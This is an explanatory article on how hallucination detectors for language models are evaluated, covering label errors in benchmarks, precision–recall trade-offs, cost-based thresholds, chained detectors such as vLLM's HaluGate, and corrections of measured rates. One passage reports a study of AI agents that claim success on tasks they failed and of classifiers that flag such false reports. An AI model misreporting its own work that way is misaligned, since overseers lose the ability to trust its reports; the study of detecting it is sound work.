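Prevalence alone can't explain the reversal, because it doesn't affect recall, which rises by more than 70 points. Either the hallucinations in the legal conversations are much easier to find, or the detectors flag most of what they see there. The false alarms point to the second explanation, since LettuceDetect's figures imply about 97 correct flags and 220 false alarms for every 100 hallucinations in DetectorEval.

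### The legal chatbot and its labelling rules

DetectorEval contains 115 conversations between legal experts and a chatbot that advises people in India on consumer complaints. The chatbot retrieves four passages from a collection of legal documents before each reply. Researchers marked each of a detector's flags as right or wrong and listed any hallucinations it missed.

Anaokar and colleagues built a detector, HalluDetect, for conversations of this kind. It retrieves twice as many passages as the chatbot did and summarizes the conversation so far. An LLM lists the statements that lack support, and a second step rates each one from 1 to 5 for severity and drops those below 4. In one conversation, the chatbot gave the location and phone numbers of a consumer court in the state of Tripura and offered to help draft a complaint. None of this was in the retrieved passages. HalluDetect flagged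 the location and phone numbers but dropped the offer of help, which it had rated 1. Using GPT-4o mini, HalluDetect had a precision of 54.3% and a recall of 94.3% on the whole test set.

Anaokar and colleagues attribute the low precision of the other two detectors to suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks, which are frequent in the chatbot's replies and rarely have a source. In their example, LettuceDetect highlighted polite phrases and a question about evidence in a reply about an injury at a tattoo parlour. The explanation also fits the high recall, because if most replies contain such remarks, a detector that flags them will flag most replies, including nearly all of those with real hallucinations. But Anaokar and colleagues give only this one example and don't count how many false alarms came from such remarks.

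The labelling rules probably contributed too. Annotators had to accept general advice, such as a suggestion to see a lawyer, and the National Consumer Helpline's phone number, which the chatbot has to give in every reply. Other phone numbers and addresses counted as hallucinations if they were missing from the sources, even if they were correct. Under the stricter rule in *RAGTruth*, a helpline number missing from the source would also be a hallucination. HalluDetect's prompts list these exemptions, so it had an advantage over two detectors that work without such instructions.

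Several other differences make the two tests hard to compare:

- **Version.** Yu and colleagues used Vectara's commercial service, while Anaokar and colleagues cite the open version of HHEM 2.1. Anaokar and colleagues also used the smaller LettuceDetect model, and Yu and colleagues don't give the size of theirs.
- **Threshold.** Yu and colleagues set HHEM's threshold at 0.5. Anaokar and colleagues report no threshold for either detector.
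- **Scoring.** Yu and colleagues counted whole answers. Anaokar and colleagues calculated precision and recall for each conversation and averaged them, so a conversation with one hallucination counts as much as one with ten.
- **Conversation history.** The annotators treated facts supplied by the user as true. A detector that compares one reply with the retrieved passages would flag those facts when the chatbot repeated them. Even HalluDetect, which has a summary of the conversation, wrongly flagged an email address that the user had provided.

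The DetectorEval labels may also favour HalluDetect. Anaokar and colleagues write that annotators used HalluDetect to flag hallucinations in the conversations. Errors it missed would then be less likely to be labelled, which would raise its measured recall.

### Audits of the RAGTruth labels

*RAGTruth*'s labels changed too. RAGTruth++ consists of 408 summaries and answers to questions from the original test set, which two annotators reviewed independently. The original labels marked 86 hallucinated spans in these responses, and the new ones mark 865, or about two per response. Blue Guardrails released the dataset publicly as *ragtruth-plus-plus*.

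Yu and colleagues then audited the whole test set to make RAGTruth-Enhance. An LLM checked every answer, and its label differed from the original in 1,546 of 2,675 cases. Two of the researchers reviewed those cases independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. The revised test set has 1.68 times as many hallucination cases and 3.1 times as many hallucinated spans as the original.

Many of the new spans are small errors that are easy to miss. One source reported that 100 people had fallen ill, 95 passengers and five crew, but the answer said 100 passengers and five crew. Another answer changed the plaintiff's name from "Joe Doe" to the more familiar "John Doe". Yu and colleagues classed 39% of the 3,540 added spans as unsupported generalizations, 25% as errors of number or logic, and 18% as inferences stated as facts.

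The original annotators' agreement was 91.8% on whole responses and 78.8% on spans, according to the Substack writer cobusgreyling. High agreement doesn't rule out missing labels, since two people who overlook the same error also agree.

The missing labels may partly explain LettuceDetect's low recall on RAGTruth++. Kovács and Recski trained it on the original RAGTruth labels, so it may have learned to ignore the same small errors that the annotators ignored.

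### How a missing label becomes a false alarm

When a detector flags a hallucination that the annotators overlooked, the flag counts as a false positive. In the earlier four-cell example, detector A checked 1,000 answers and caught 400 of the 500 hallucinations, with 100 false alarms. Suppose the annotators had overlooked 200 of the 500 hallucinations and labelled those answers sound. Detector A's verdicts would be the same, but its scores would depend on how many of those 200 answers it had flagged.

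| | Complete labels | 200 missing, detector flagged 160 of them | 200 missing, detector flagged 120 of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 240 | 280 |
| False positives | 100 | 260 | 220 |
| False negatives | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| True negatives | 400 | 440 | 480 |
| Precision | 80% | 48% | 56% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 93.3% |
| F1 | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 68% | 76% |

In the middle column, the detector catches hallucinations the annotators overlooked as often as it catches the others. Each of these catches counts as a false positive, so its measured precision drops by 32 points, while its recall stays the same. In the last column, it tends to miss the same subtle errors as the annotators, and because those misses count as correct, its measured recall is 13 points too high.

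Adding the missing labels to a test set raises a detector's precision and often lowers its recall. This matches the results on RAGTruth++, where both detectors appear strict. Missing labels are a less likely cause of the low precision on DetectorEval, because researchers judged every flag there individually.

Cecil and Freedman (2026) give an extreme real example in *Beyond Majority Vote*. They used GPT-5 as a judge to look for factual errors, rather than ungrounded claims, in chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. When they used only the labels on which all the first annotators agreed, six of 1,339 sections contained an error. The judge found five of the six, but its precision was only 2%. Medical experts and fact-checkers then reviewed the disputed sections, including those that only the judge had flagged. Measured against either group's labels, the same verdicts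 had a precision of 90%.

Not all of that rise comes from correcting labels, because the first figure leaves out 402 sections on which the annotators disagreed. When two medical experts reviewed the same section, they too reached the same verdict only 81% of the time. But the first annotators clearly missed a lot. Judged against the experts' labels, a single annotator had a recall of only 21%, compared with 71% for GPT-5.

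### Audits that start from an LLM's disagreements

If people audit a test set by reviewing only the answers where an LLM disputes the original label, the new labels can favour detectors similar to that LLM. The LLM's correct flags get into the new labels, but if another detector finds an error that both the LLM and the original annotators missed, nobody reviews it, and the flag still counts as a false alarm. The LLM's explanation may also sway reviewers. In Cecil and Freedman's study, some experts who first saw no error in a section changed their minds after reading the comments on it.

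Cecil and Freedman tested new runs of the GPT-5 judge and runs that used Gemini instead. Flags from these runs were not used to choose sections for review. Both sets of runs had lower precision and recall than the original run, which is consistent with the original run having had an advantage. Their recall was still far higher than a single annotator's.

For RAGTruth-Enhance, the bias is probably limited. Yu and colleagues checked 70 of the 1,129 answers on which the LLM and the original label agreed, and more than 98% of the labels were correct. With one error in 70, the true error rate could be as high as about 8%, or roughly 90 answers, which is far fewer than the 676 answers in which the audit found a first hallucination.

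The detector scores don't suggest a large bias either. RT4CHART, which relies on an LLM, leads HHEM, a trained classifier, by about four points in balanced accuracy on RAGTruth++ but by only one or two points on RAGTruth-Enhance. If the LLM audit had strongly favoured LLM-based detectors, the lead should have been larger on RAGTruth-Enhance. This is weak evidence, however, because the two sets contain different mixes of answers. Blue Guardrails, which published RAGTruth++, also sells an LLM-based detector and so has a commercial interest in how such detectors score.

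### Labels with known errors

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of bad labels by scoring the same detectors on TRIVIA+ against five sets of labels. One was the clean set, based on several human votes per sentence. Another used the plain LLM judge's verdicts as labels. The other three were copies of the clean set with 15% of the labels changed. One copy took its changes from the dissenting votes of particular annotators, another took them from dissenting votes chosen at random, and the third flipped labels at random. The table gives the F1 scores.

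| Detector | Clean labels | LLM judge's labels | Particular annotators' dissent | Random dissenting votes | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | **69.4%** | – | 68.0% | **65.1%** | 60.9% |
| Judge with three examples | 69.2% | **92.9%** | **68.2%** | 63.6% | 61.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.5% | 76.3% | 67.8% | 64.4% | 61.1% |
| Judge with improved prompt | 67.0% | 91.2% | 66.4% | 62.2% | 60.7% |
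| Trained Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 70.8% | 66.4% | 61.2% | **62.0%** |

Using the plain LLM judge's verdicts as labels raises the F1 of the judge with three examples by almost 24 points, even though its own verdicts stay the same. Both judges use the same model and tend to make the same mistakes. The number of shared mistakes can be calculated from the published figures. The judges disagreed on about 45 of the 645 answers. Against the clean labels, the plain judge made 162 mistakes and the one with examples made 169. Whenever two yes-or-no verdicts differ, exactly one is wrong, so the judges shared about (162 + 169 − 45) / 2 = 143 mistakes. All of these count as correct when the plain judge's verdicts are the labels.

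SelfCheckGPT and the Mistral model also gain F1, but part of their gain comes from the higher prevalence of hallucination labels. The plain judge labeled 47% of the answers hallucinated, compared with 35% in the clean labels. This difference alone raises the F1 of a detector that flags every answer from 51.6% to 64.3%. The Mistral model's accuracy, however, fell from 72.7% to 68.5%.

Human mistakes had a smaller effect. Using particular annotators' dissenting votes barely changed F1, while using dissenting votes chosen at random lowered it by three to six points. Chen and colleagues suggest that annotators disagree mostly on hard answers, which the detectors often get wrong anyway. Random label flips also affect easy answers, and they lowered F1 by four to nine points.

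Even careful annotators make many mistakes on this material. After two rounds of training, Chen and colleagues' annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. If their errors were independent, two annotators who agreed would have been right about 92% of the time with two possible labels, and more often with the four they actually had, because they would be less likely to pick the same wrong label by chance. The lower actual figure suggests that some sentences mislead several people.

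Labelling errors on single sentences also add up when one bad sentence is enough to count the whole answer as hallucinated. If each sentence is labelled with 89% accuracy and errors are independent, only 56% of sound five-sentence answers would have every sentence labelled correctly. The clean labels should be more accurate than this, because Chen and colleagues removed the least accurate annotators and collected up to six votes per sentence.

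Bad labels affected scores less in training than in testing. When Chen and colleagues trained the Mistral model on each flawed set and tested it on clean labels, its F1 fell by only two to three points.

### Hallucinations written on purpose

Some benchmarks avoid much of the labelling by having a model write false answers. For the question-answering part of HaluEval, researchers told GPT-3.5 to produce a hallucinated answer to each question and paired it with a correct one. On this part, a Mistral model trained by Chen and colleagues leads the other detectors on every measure, with 99.9% precision, 99.3% recall and 99.6% accuracy. On answers with naturally occurring hallucinations, its F1 is only 66% to 67%.

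| Detector | HaluEval F1 | RAGTruth F1 | TRIVIA+ F1 | HaluEval AUROC | RAGTruth AUROC | TRIVIA+ AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Mistral 7B | **99.6%** | **67.1%** | 66.3% | **99.9%** | **87.1%** | 77.7% |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.9% | 34.6% | 67.5% | 90.6% | 58.6% | **79.5%** |
| LLM judge | 82.5% | 61.7% | **69.4%** | 81.5% | 82.5% | 76.6% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that deliberately generated hallucinations are easier to detect than natural ones. When they plotted the answers by their embeddings, HaluEval's hallucinated answers were separate from the non-hallucinated ones, while natural hallucinations were mixed in with non-hallucinated answers. A trained classifier could score highly on HaluEval by learning how GPT-3.5 writes false answers, without comparing them with the source. Goswami and Kurra's trained detector did far better on HaluEval's questions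 than on its summaries or dialogues.

This conclusion doesn't hold for the plain LLM judge. Its F1 is 21 points lower on RAGTruth than on HaluEval, but its AUROC is slightly higher. Its F1 is lower because only about 18% of the RAGTruth test answers are hallucinated, compared with half of the HaluEval answers. The judge had no training examples from either dataset, so it could not learn the style of the false answers.

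SelfCheckGPT had no such training either, but its AUROC is 32 points higher on HaluEval than on RAGTruth. HaluEval's sources are short, with a median of 321 characters, so the answers SelfCheckGPT generates for comparison may usually be right and therefore disagree with HaluEval's deliberately false ones.

### Labels made by counting shared words

Other studies create labels automatically by comparing an answer with a reference answer. A common method is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, then combines the shared fraction of each text into an F1 score. Researchers often label an answer as hallucinated if it scores below 0.3.

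This rule penalizes correct answers for being long. If the reference answer is "Paris", a correct answer of n words that includes "Paris" shares one word with the reference and scores 2/(n + 1). A five-word answer scores 0.33 and counts as correct, while a six-word answer scores 0.29 and counts as hallucinated.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE labels with three people's judgments of 200 answers from a Mistral model. The people judged whether each answer was factually correct, and the model was given no source. ROUGE caught 95.7% of the wrong answers (recall), but only 40.1% of the answers it labelled hallucinated were wrong (precision). GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, had the same recall and a precision of 73.6%. The sample deliberately included many cases where ROUGE and GPT-4o mini disagreed, so both methods would probably do better on ordinary answers.

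Switching from ROUGE labels to the judge's labels changed many detectors' scores. On questions that people had typed into Google, the AUROC of perplexity for the Mistral model fell from 85.2% to 58.4%, a drop of 26.8 points, or 31% of the original score. *The Illusion of Progress* reports a 45.9% drop, which is the difference divided by the lower score.

The detectors' ranking also changed. With ROUGE labels, eRank, which measures how varied a model's internal activity is, had the highest AUROC of the six detectors on these questions, at 92.5%. With the judge's labels, eRank fell to 67.8%, and semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between repeated answers, came first with 72.9%. Answer length probably explains much of the change. A detector whose score rises with length will agree with labels that treat long answers as wrong, and *The Illusion of Progress* found that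 simple measures of length could match much more complex detectors.

The gap between the two sets of labels usually shrank when the model was first given five example answers. Its answers were then closer in format to the references, so the word counts were less misleading. ROUGE did not inflate every score, since one entropy measure's average AUROC for a Llama model was seven points higher with the judge's labels.

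Rankings also vary when the tasks define errors differently. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores on *RAGTruth* and three tests of factual knowledge. One of these tests counted an error whenever the model failed to reject a question about something that doesn't exist. The rankings changed considerably between tasks and between the models that wrote the answers, but several scores were consistently near the bottom.

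### Two very different results for SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT has a precision of 20.9% on *RAGTruth* in Chen and colleagues' study and 84.3% in Yu and colleagues' study; the two tests differ in almost every way.

| | Chen and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 20.9% | 84.3% |
| Recall | 93.8% | 14.3% |
| How it compares answers | Entailment model | Prompted LLM |
| New answers generated | 3 | 10 |
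| Threshold | Highest F1 on the test answers | 0.5 |
| Material | 875 answers to questions | 408 answers to questions and summaries |
| Labels | Original | RAGTruth++ |
| Prevalence | About 18% | About 74% |

The difference in precision comes mostly from prevalence, the share of answers that are hallucinated. Chen and colleagues' version flags 93.8% of the hallucinated answers and about 77% of the sound ones. At those rates, its precision would be about 77% on a test set where 74% of answers were hallucinated, which accounts for 56 of the 63 percentage points between the two studies. The higher prevalence comes partly from the new labels and partly from the choice of answers.

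The most obvious cause of the gap in recall is the threshold; prevalence can't explain it. Chen and colleagues' version, tuned for F1, flagged about 80% of the answers, while Yu and colleagues' version, with a threshold of 0.5, flagged about 12%. The different ways of comparing answers and the harder RAGTruth++ labels may also matter, but neither study varied them separately.

SelfCheckGPT was only slightly better than chance on these answers in both studies, despite the 63-point gap in precision. Its balanced accuracy was about 58% in Chen and colleagues' test and 53% in Yu and colleagues' test.

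## What the trade-off costs in systems that people use

Suppose a company's assistant gives 100,000 answers a day, of which 2,000 (2%) are hallucinated and 98,000 are sound. The company can run a lenient detector, with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, or a strict one, with 50% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Lenient detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations caught (of 2,000) | 1,600 | 1,000 |
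| False alarms (of 98,000) | 4,900 | 980 |
| Precision | 24.6% | 50.5% |
| F1 | 37.6% | 50.3% |
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 98.0% |

Three quarters of the lenient detector's flags are false alarms, because there are 49 sound answers for every hallucinated one. On a test set with equal numbers of sound and hallucinated answers, its precision would be 94.1% and its F1 86.5%, 20 points higher than the strict detector's. On the company's traffic, its F1 is 13 points lower than the strict detector's.

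Neither F1 score reflects how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. Switching from the strict detector to the lenient one catches 600 more hallucinations but adds 3,920 false alarms, or about 6.5 for each extra catch. The lenient detector is better only if a miss does more than about 6.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. If half of the answers were hallucinated, the break-even ratio would be 0.13. Flagging all 100,000 answers would beat the lenient detector only if a miss did more than about 233 times as much harm as a false alarm.

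### The threshold that minimizes cost

If a detector gives calibrated probabilities, the company can work out the best threshold directly. Let a miss cost r times as much as a false alarm, and let p be the probability that an answer is hallucinated. Leaving the answer alone costs r × p on average, and flagging it costs 1 − p. Flagging is cheaper when

p > 1 / (1 + r)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, as it is for accuracy. If a miss is 6.5 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 13%, and if a miss is 99 times as bad, it is 1%.

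The probabilities have to be calibrated for the company's traffic. A detector calibrated on an evenly split test set will give probabilities that are far too high when only 2% of answers are hallucinated. If nothing else differs, dividing the odds by 49 corrects this. A score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, then becomes a probability of about 16%, and the 13% threshold corresponds to a score of about 88%.

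A developer who tunes for F1 is also choosing how much worse to consider a miss than a false alarm, usually without knowing it. The best threshold for F1 is half the maximum F1, so the implied ratio is r = 2/F1 − 1, where F1 is that maximum. A maximum of 80% implies that a miss is 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and a maximum of 40% implies that it is four times as bad.

### Blocking, reviewing and measuring

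When software automatically blocks flagged answers, each false alarm withholds a sound answer from a user. *HalluGuard* (2026) argues for high recall under "tight false-positive budgets" and reports its detector's recall at false-positive rates of 5% and 10%. When hallucinations are rare, most flags at those rates would be false alarms. If 2% of answers were hallucinated, a detector would have a precision of only 29% at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 17% at 10%, even if it caught every hallucination.

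False alarms can do more damage if software rewrites the flagged text. In the cardiology study by Masimov and colleagues, GPT-5.4 rewrote each claim that the checker rejected, which fixed 38 of the 59 distinct hallucinations. But the checker had also wrongly rejected 75 distinct claims that agreed with the guidelines, and rewriting turned 15 of those into errors. Rewriting had introduced 17 of the 49 real errors that the checker still flagged in the final answers.

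If flagged answers go to a human reviewer, a false alarm takes a few minutes to check. At two minutes per answer, the lenient detector's 6,500 daily flags would take about 217 hours to review and the strict detector's 1,980 about 66 hours. The rule changes slightly because the reviewer also spends time on correct flags. An answer is now worth reviewing if p is greater than the cost of a review divided by the harm the review would prevent. This usually favours recall, which is why Yu and colleagues prefer recall for auditing.

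Staff can review only so many answers, so it makes sense to compare detectors at the same number of flags. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) does this for a related problem, AI agents that report success on tasks they failed. When each method flagged 10% of the cases, a small trained classifier found 72% of the false reports and the best LLM judge found 13%. Random flagging would have found 10%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, so the paper recommends using it to choose what people should review and advises against using it alone.

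When a detector is used to measure how often a model hallucinates, false alarms raise the estimate and misses lower it. The lenient detector flags 6.5% of answers, more than three times the true rate. The strict detector flags 1.98%, which is nearly right only because its 1,000 misses happen to almost cancel its 980 false alarms. If the true rate doubled to 4%, it would flag 2.96%, and the company would see only about half of the increase.

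### Hallucinations in real conversations

Most test sets use questions that researchers wrote or collected. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) instead built the AuthenHallu benchmark from conversations that people had with 25 language models between April and August 2023. They kept English conversations with exactly two questions and two answers, removed toxic ones and those about stories or code, and sampled 400 across the remaining topics.

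Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers in AuthenHallu, or 31.4%. The rate was 60% each for questions about maths and questions about dates. The dataset has no source documents, and its definition of hallucination is broader than a lack of groundedness. Of the 251 hallucinations, 157 were factual errors, 85 didn't fit the user's request and nine contradicted the conversation.

Ren and colleagues tested six open models as judges. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

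| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | **63.3%** | 64.5% | **63.9%** | 17.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.9% | **72.1%** | 61.7% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.9% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.4% | 49.0% | 51.6% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 45.8% | 50.8% | 15.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.0% | 27.9% | 38.5% | **7.8%** |

Qwen3 has the highest F1 and precision, and Gemma has the highest recall. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of 47.8%. Mistral scores below that, and three other judges score only slightly above it. Showing the judges the earlier part of the conversation raised Qwen3's F1 to 64.3%, with higher precision and lower recall, but lowered F1 for the other five.

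Ren and colleagues emphasize the misses and consider these models unsuitable for medicine or law. The false alarms would be at least as serious in a system where hallucinations are rare. With Qwen3's error rates, the company in the example would catch about 1,290 hallucinations a day and raise nearly 16,800 false alarms, for a precision of 7%.

People also disagree about these answers, which is part of the problem. On the 200 conversations that all three annotators labelled, the average F1 between pairs of annotators was 73.8%, only ten points above Qwen3's score. A single annotator labelled the other 200.

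### Records from deployed systems

AuthenHallu tests judges on old conversations. There are few published records of how guardrails perform on live traffic, and they leave out most of the figures a buyer would want.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a checker for the output of AI agents in a production system. Its developers first ran it in shadow mode, in which it recorded verdicts but couldn't act on them. On its first run, a rule meant to catch repetitive, fabricated text flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources shared. The false alarm would have recurred every day. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the checker then ran for 26 days without flagging anything.

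That record is good evidence for running a checker in shadow mode first, but much weaker evidence about accuracy, because a checker that never flags anything raises no false alarms while missing every error. An earlier offline test included only four sound cases, and the checker passed all four, which is still compatible with a false-positive rate of about 50%.

*K-FinHallu* (2026) reports on a financial chatbot in use in Korea. Experts inspected 434 responses flagged as errors and confirmed that 224 (51.6%) were hallucinations. From this, the study estimates that about 21.9% of all responses were hallucinated. The flagged responses included other kinds of errors, so the 51.6% is not a detector's precision. The 21.9% estimate leaves out any hallucinations that nobody flagged.

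The results of developers' own tests can look better than they are. OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails* (2024), a tutorial, reports 97% precision and 100% recall for a GPT-4o judge on customer-service chats that GPT-4o had also written. The positive class is "accurate", so 100% recall means that the guardrail passed every sentence from the accurate replies. A guardrail that passed everything would get the same two scores if 3% of the sentences came from inaccurate replies. The scores therefore don't show what share of hallucinations the guardrail caught.

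Masimov and colleagues' system was an experiment, but they did check for misses. A doctor who couldn't see the checker's verdicts reviewed 100 claims it had accepted, and the results suggest that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong. The checker accepted 14,274 claims across all the runs, so at that rate it would have missed about 452 errors, compared with the 284 it caught. Its recall would then be about 39%, or anywhere from 23% to 75% given the small sample. Its false-positive rate was only about 2%, yet more than half of its flags were false alarms. These figures are close to those of the strict detector in the example.

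### Flagging when either detector fires, or only when both do

A company with two detectors can raise recall by flagging an answer if either detector flags it, or raise precision by flagging it only if both do. The table combines the lenient and strict detectors on the assumption that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
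| Both must flag | 800 | 49 | 94.2% | 40% |
| Strict detector alone | 1,000 | 980 | 50.5% | 50% |
| Lenient detector alone | 1,600 | 4,900 | 24.6% | 80% |
| Either may flag | 1,800 | 5,831 | 23.6% | 90% |

Requiring both detectors to agree removes 95% of the strict detector's false alarms but only a fifth of its correct flags. In this case, the lenient detector alone is never the best choice. Requiring both flags is best when a missed hallucination is less than about 4.7 times as bad as a false alarm. The strict detector alone is best from there to about 6.1 times, and accepting a flag from either detector is best above that.

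Real detectors tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces these gains. If the lenient detector flagged everything the strict one did, accepting either flag would give the same results as the lenient detector alone, and requiring both would give the same results as the strict one alone. Ren and colleagues tried three majority votes among their judges, and none of them beat the best single model on precision, recall or F1.

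Masimov and colleagues found a strong overlap between two models' mistakes. They had GPT-5.4 recheck all 606 of the original checker's flags, using the same prompt and passages. It confirmed 234 of the 284 real errors, but also 149 of the 322 false alarms. It rejected only 11 of 300 claims that the checker had accepted. If the two models' mistakes were independent, GPT-5.4 would have confirmed only about a dozen of the false alarms.

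Requiring both models to agree would still have raised precision from 46.9% to 61.1%, but it would have lost 18% of the catches. Disagreement between them was also useful. Three of the 11 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 rejected were wrong, compared with two of the 89 others that the doctor reviewed. Masimov and colleagues suggest sending disputed claims to human reviewers, although 11 claims is a very small sample.

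### Running a cheap detector before an expensive one

Running two detectors on every answer is expensive, so developers often run the second one on only some of them. In one design, a cheap detector with high recall screens every answer, and a more precise but expensive one checks only the answers that the first one flags. With the lenient detector as the screen, the second detector would run on 6.5% of answers. The final results are the same as when both detectors run on every answer and both must flag it, so this design can't catch any hallucination that the first detector misses.

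*MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, used a chain of this kind to compare language models. The 70-billion-parameter version of Lynx checked 2,989 answers from each model, and GPT-5 then rechecked the ones Lynx flagged. Lynx's precision was between 36% and 57%, and many of the answers it flagged were merely incomplete or declined to help.

Another design sends each question to one of two detectors. *HalluScan* (2026) estimates that sending 40% of questions to a lightweight entailment model, and the rest to a method that generates five extra answers, would cut computation by a factor of about 1.7. AUROC would fall from 68.8% to 63.4%. Because chance level is 50%, this would remove nearly 30% of the second method's advantage over guessing, although *HalluScan* describes it as a relative decrease of only 7.8%. For safety-critical uses, the paper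 recommends the second method for every question.

#### HaluGate

vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, has published a detailed description of a chain called HaluGate. It checks answers against data that the model has fetched with a software tool. In vLLM's example, the tool reports that the Eiffel Tower was built in 1887–1889 and is 330 metres tall, and the model answers that it was built in 1950 and is 500 metres tall. HaluGate handles an answer in four steps:

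1. A small classifier reads the user's question and decides whether the answer needs fact-checking. Requests for poems, code or opinions skip the remaining steps. The classifier was 96.4% accurate on validation data and takes about 12 milliseconds.
2. If the question needs checking but no tool has supplied any data, HaluGate marks the answer as unverified. Otherwise a token-level detector modelled on LettuceDetect marks unsupported spans, using a threshold of 0.8. This takes about 45 milliseconds.
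3. An entailment model compares each span with the tool's data. It drops the span if the data support it, and otherwise labels it as a contradiction or as unverifiable. This takes about 18 milliseconds.
4. Depending on the settings, HaluGate adds a warning to the answer's technical headers or its text, blocks the answer, or only logs the result.

The whole chain typically adds 76 milliseconds, which is fast enough to check answers before users see them. vLLM estimates that using GPT-4 as a judge takes two to five seconds.

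The detection chain's weak point is its recall. According to vLLM, the token detector alone has an F1 of 59%, it misses nearly half of the hallucinations, and a third of its flags are wrong. That corresponds to a recall of about 53% and a precision of about 67%. Neither the first classifier nor the entailment model can recover a missed hallucination, because they can only prevent or remove flags. Even if the entailment model removed every false alarm and kept every correct flag, F1 would rise only to about 69%. vLLM doesn't report precision or recall for the complete chain.

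vLLM describes the token detector as the source of recall and the entailment model as the source of precision. For that division of labour, a threshold of 0.8 seems too strict. A lower one would let the detector pass more doubtful spans to the entailment model, which could then remove some of the additional false alarms.

The claimed savings are also hard to follow. vLLM reports an efficiency gain of 72.2% from skipping the roughly 35% of questions that aren't factual. Skipping 35% of the checks should save at most about 35% of the work, unless the skipped checks are unusually long.

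The choice of actions is more convincing. Contradictions get a severity of 4 and unverifiable spans a severity of 2, so a company can block answers that contain contradictions and add a warning to those with unverifiable spans. A false alarm does less harm when it adds a warning than when it blocks an answer, so a lower threshold for warnings is justified.

### Correcting a measured hallucination rate

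If a detector's recall and specificity are known, it is possible to correct the rate it reports. Let t be the true hallucination rate, R the recall and S the specificity. The detector flags a share R of the hallucinated answers and a share 1 − S of the sound ones, so the flagged share f is

f = tR + (1 − t)(1 − S)

Solving for t gives

t = (f + S − 1) / (R + S − 1)

The lenient detector flags 6.5% of answers, so the corrected rate is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75, or 2%, which is the true rate.

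*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978 for medical screening. The paper also shows that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. The lenient detector overstates hallucination rates below 20% and understates higher ones.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of recall and specificity, which have to come from answers that people have labelled. If the company estimated the lenient detector's specificity at 94% instead of 95%, it would calculate a hallucination rate of 0.7%, while an estimate of 96% would give 3.3%.

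Suppose the company measures specificity on 1,000 sound answers and recall on 100 hallucinated ones. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a 95% margin of error on the corrected rate of about ±1.8 points for the lenient detector and ±1.3 points for the strict one. The strict detector gives the better estimate because most of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate when hallucinations are rare.

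If the company instead used no detector and had people label 1,100 randomly chosen answers, the margin of error would be about ±0.8 points. Lee and colleagues find that a corrected judge can give a smaller margin than human labels alone, depending on the true rate and the judge's error rates, but it doesn't in this example.

#### When one correction doesn't fit every model

Measuring a judge's error rates once and using them for every model saves on labelling, which is expensive, but it can badly distort comparisons between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with judges that decided whether answers to exam questions were correct. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind.

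The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Recall plus specificity minus one was only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. This quantity is the denominator of the correction, so the smaller it is, the more any mismatch in the error rates affects the result. Correcting each model separately removed the confident wrong answer but left a margin of error too wide to be useful. Fiedler recommends checking the denominator for every model and making weaker claims when it is small or varies.

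*MAM-AI* had a different problem, which was that Lynx missed hallucinations. GPT-5 also judged 50 of the answers that Lynx had passed for each combination of model and prompt, and the study used the results to estimate how many hallucinations Lynx had missed. Including these estimated misses raised the hallucination rate for one version of Qwen3.5 from 0.97%, the lowest in the study, to 96.0%, the highest.

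*MAM-AI* rejects the higher figure as mostly a measure of answer length. Qwen3.5 writes long answers, and GPT-5 counted sound medical advice as unsupported if it wasn't in the three passages supplied. But under a groundedness standard, such advice is a hallucination. The higher figure implies that GPT-5 rejected about 48 of the 50 answers, which is too many for the small sample to explain. Either GPT-5 was far too strict or Lynx missed nearly every hallucination, and neither rate is reliable until people label some of these answers.

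### Leaderboards scored by one detector

Vectara ranks language models by how often they hallucinate when summarizing more than 7,700 articles. Its HHEM detector scores each summary, and the published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, with no correction for the detector's errors. In the first results from the current version, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and those of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%.

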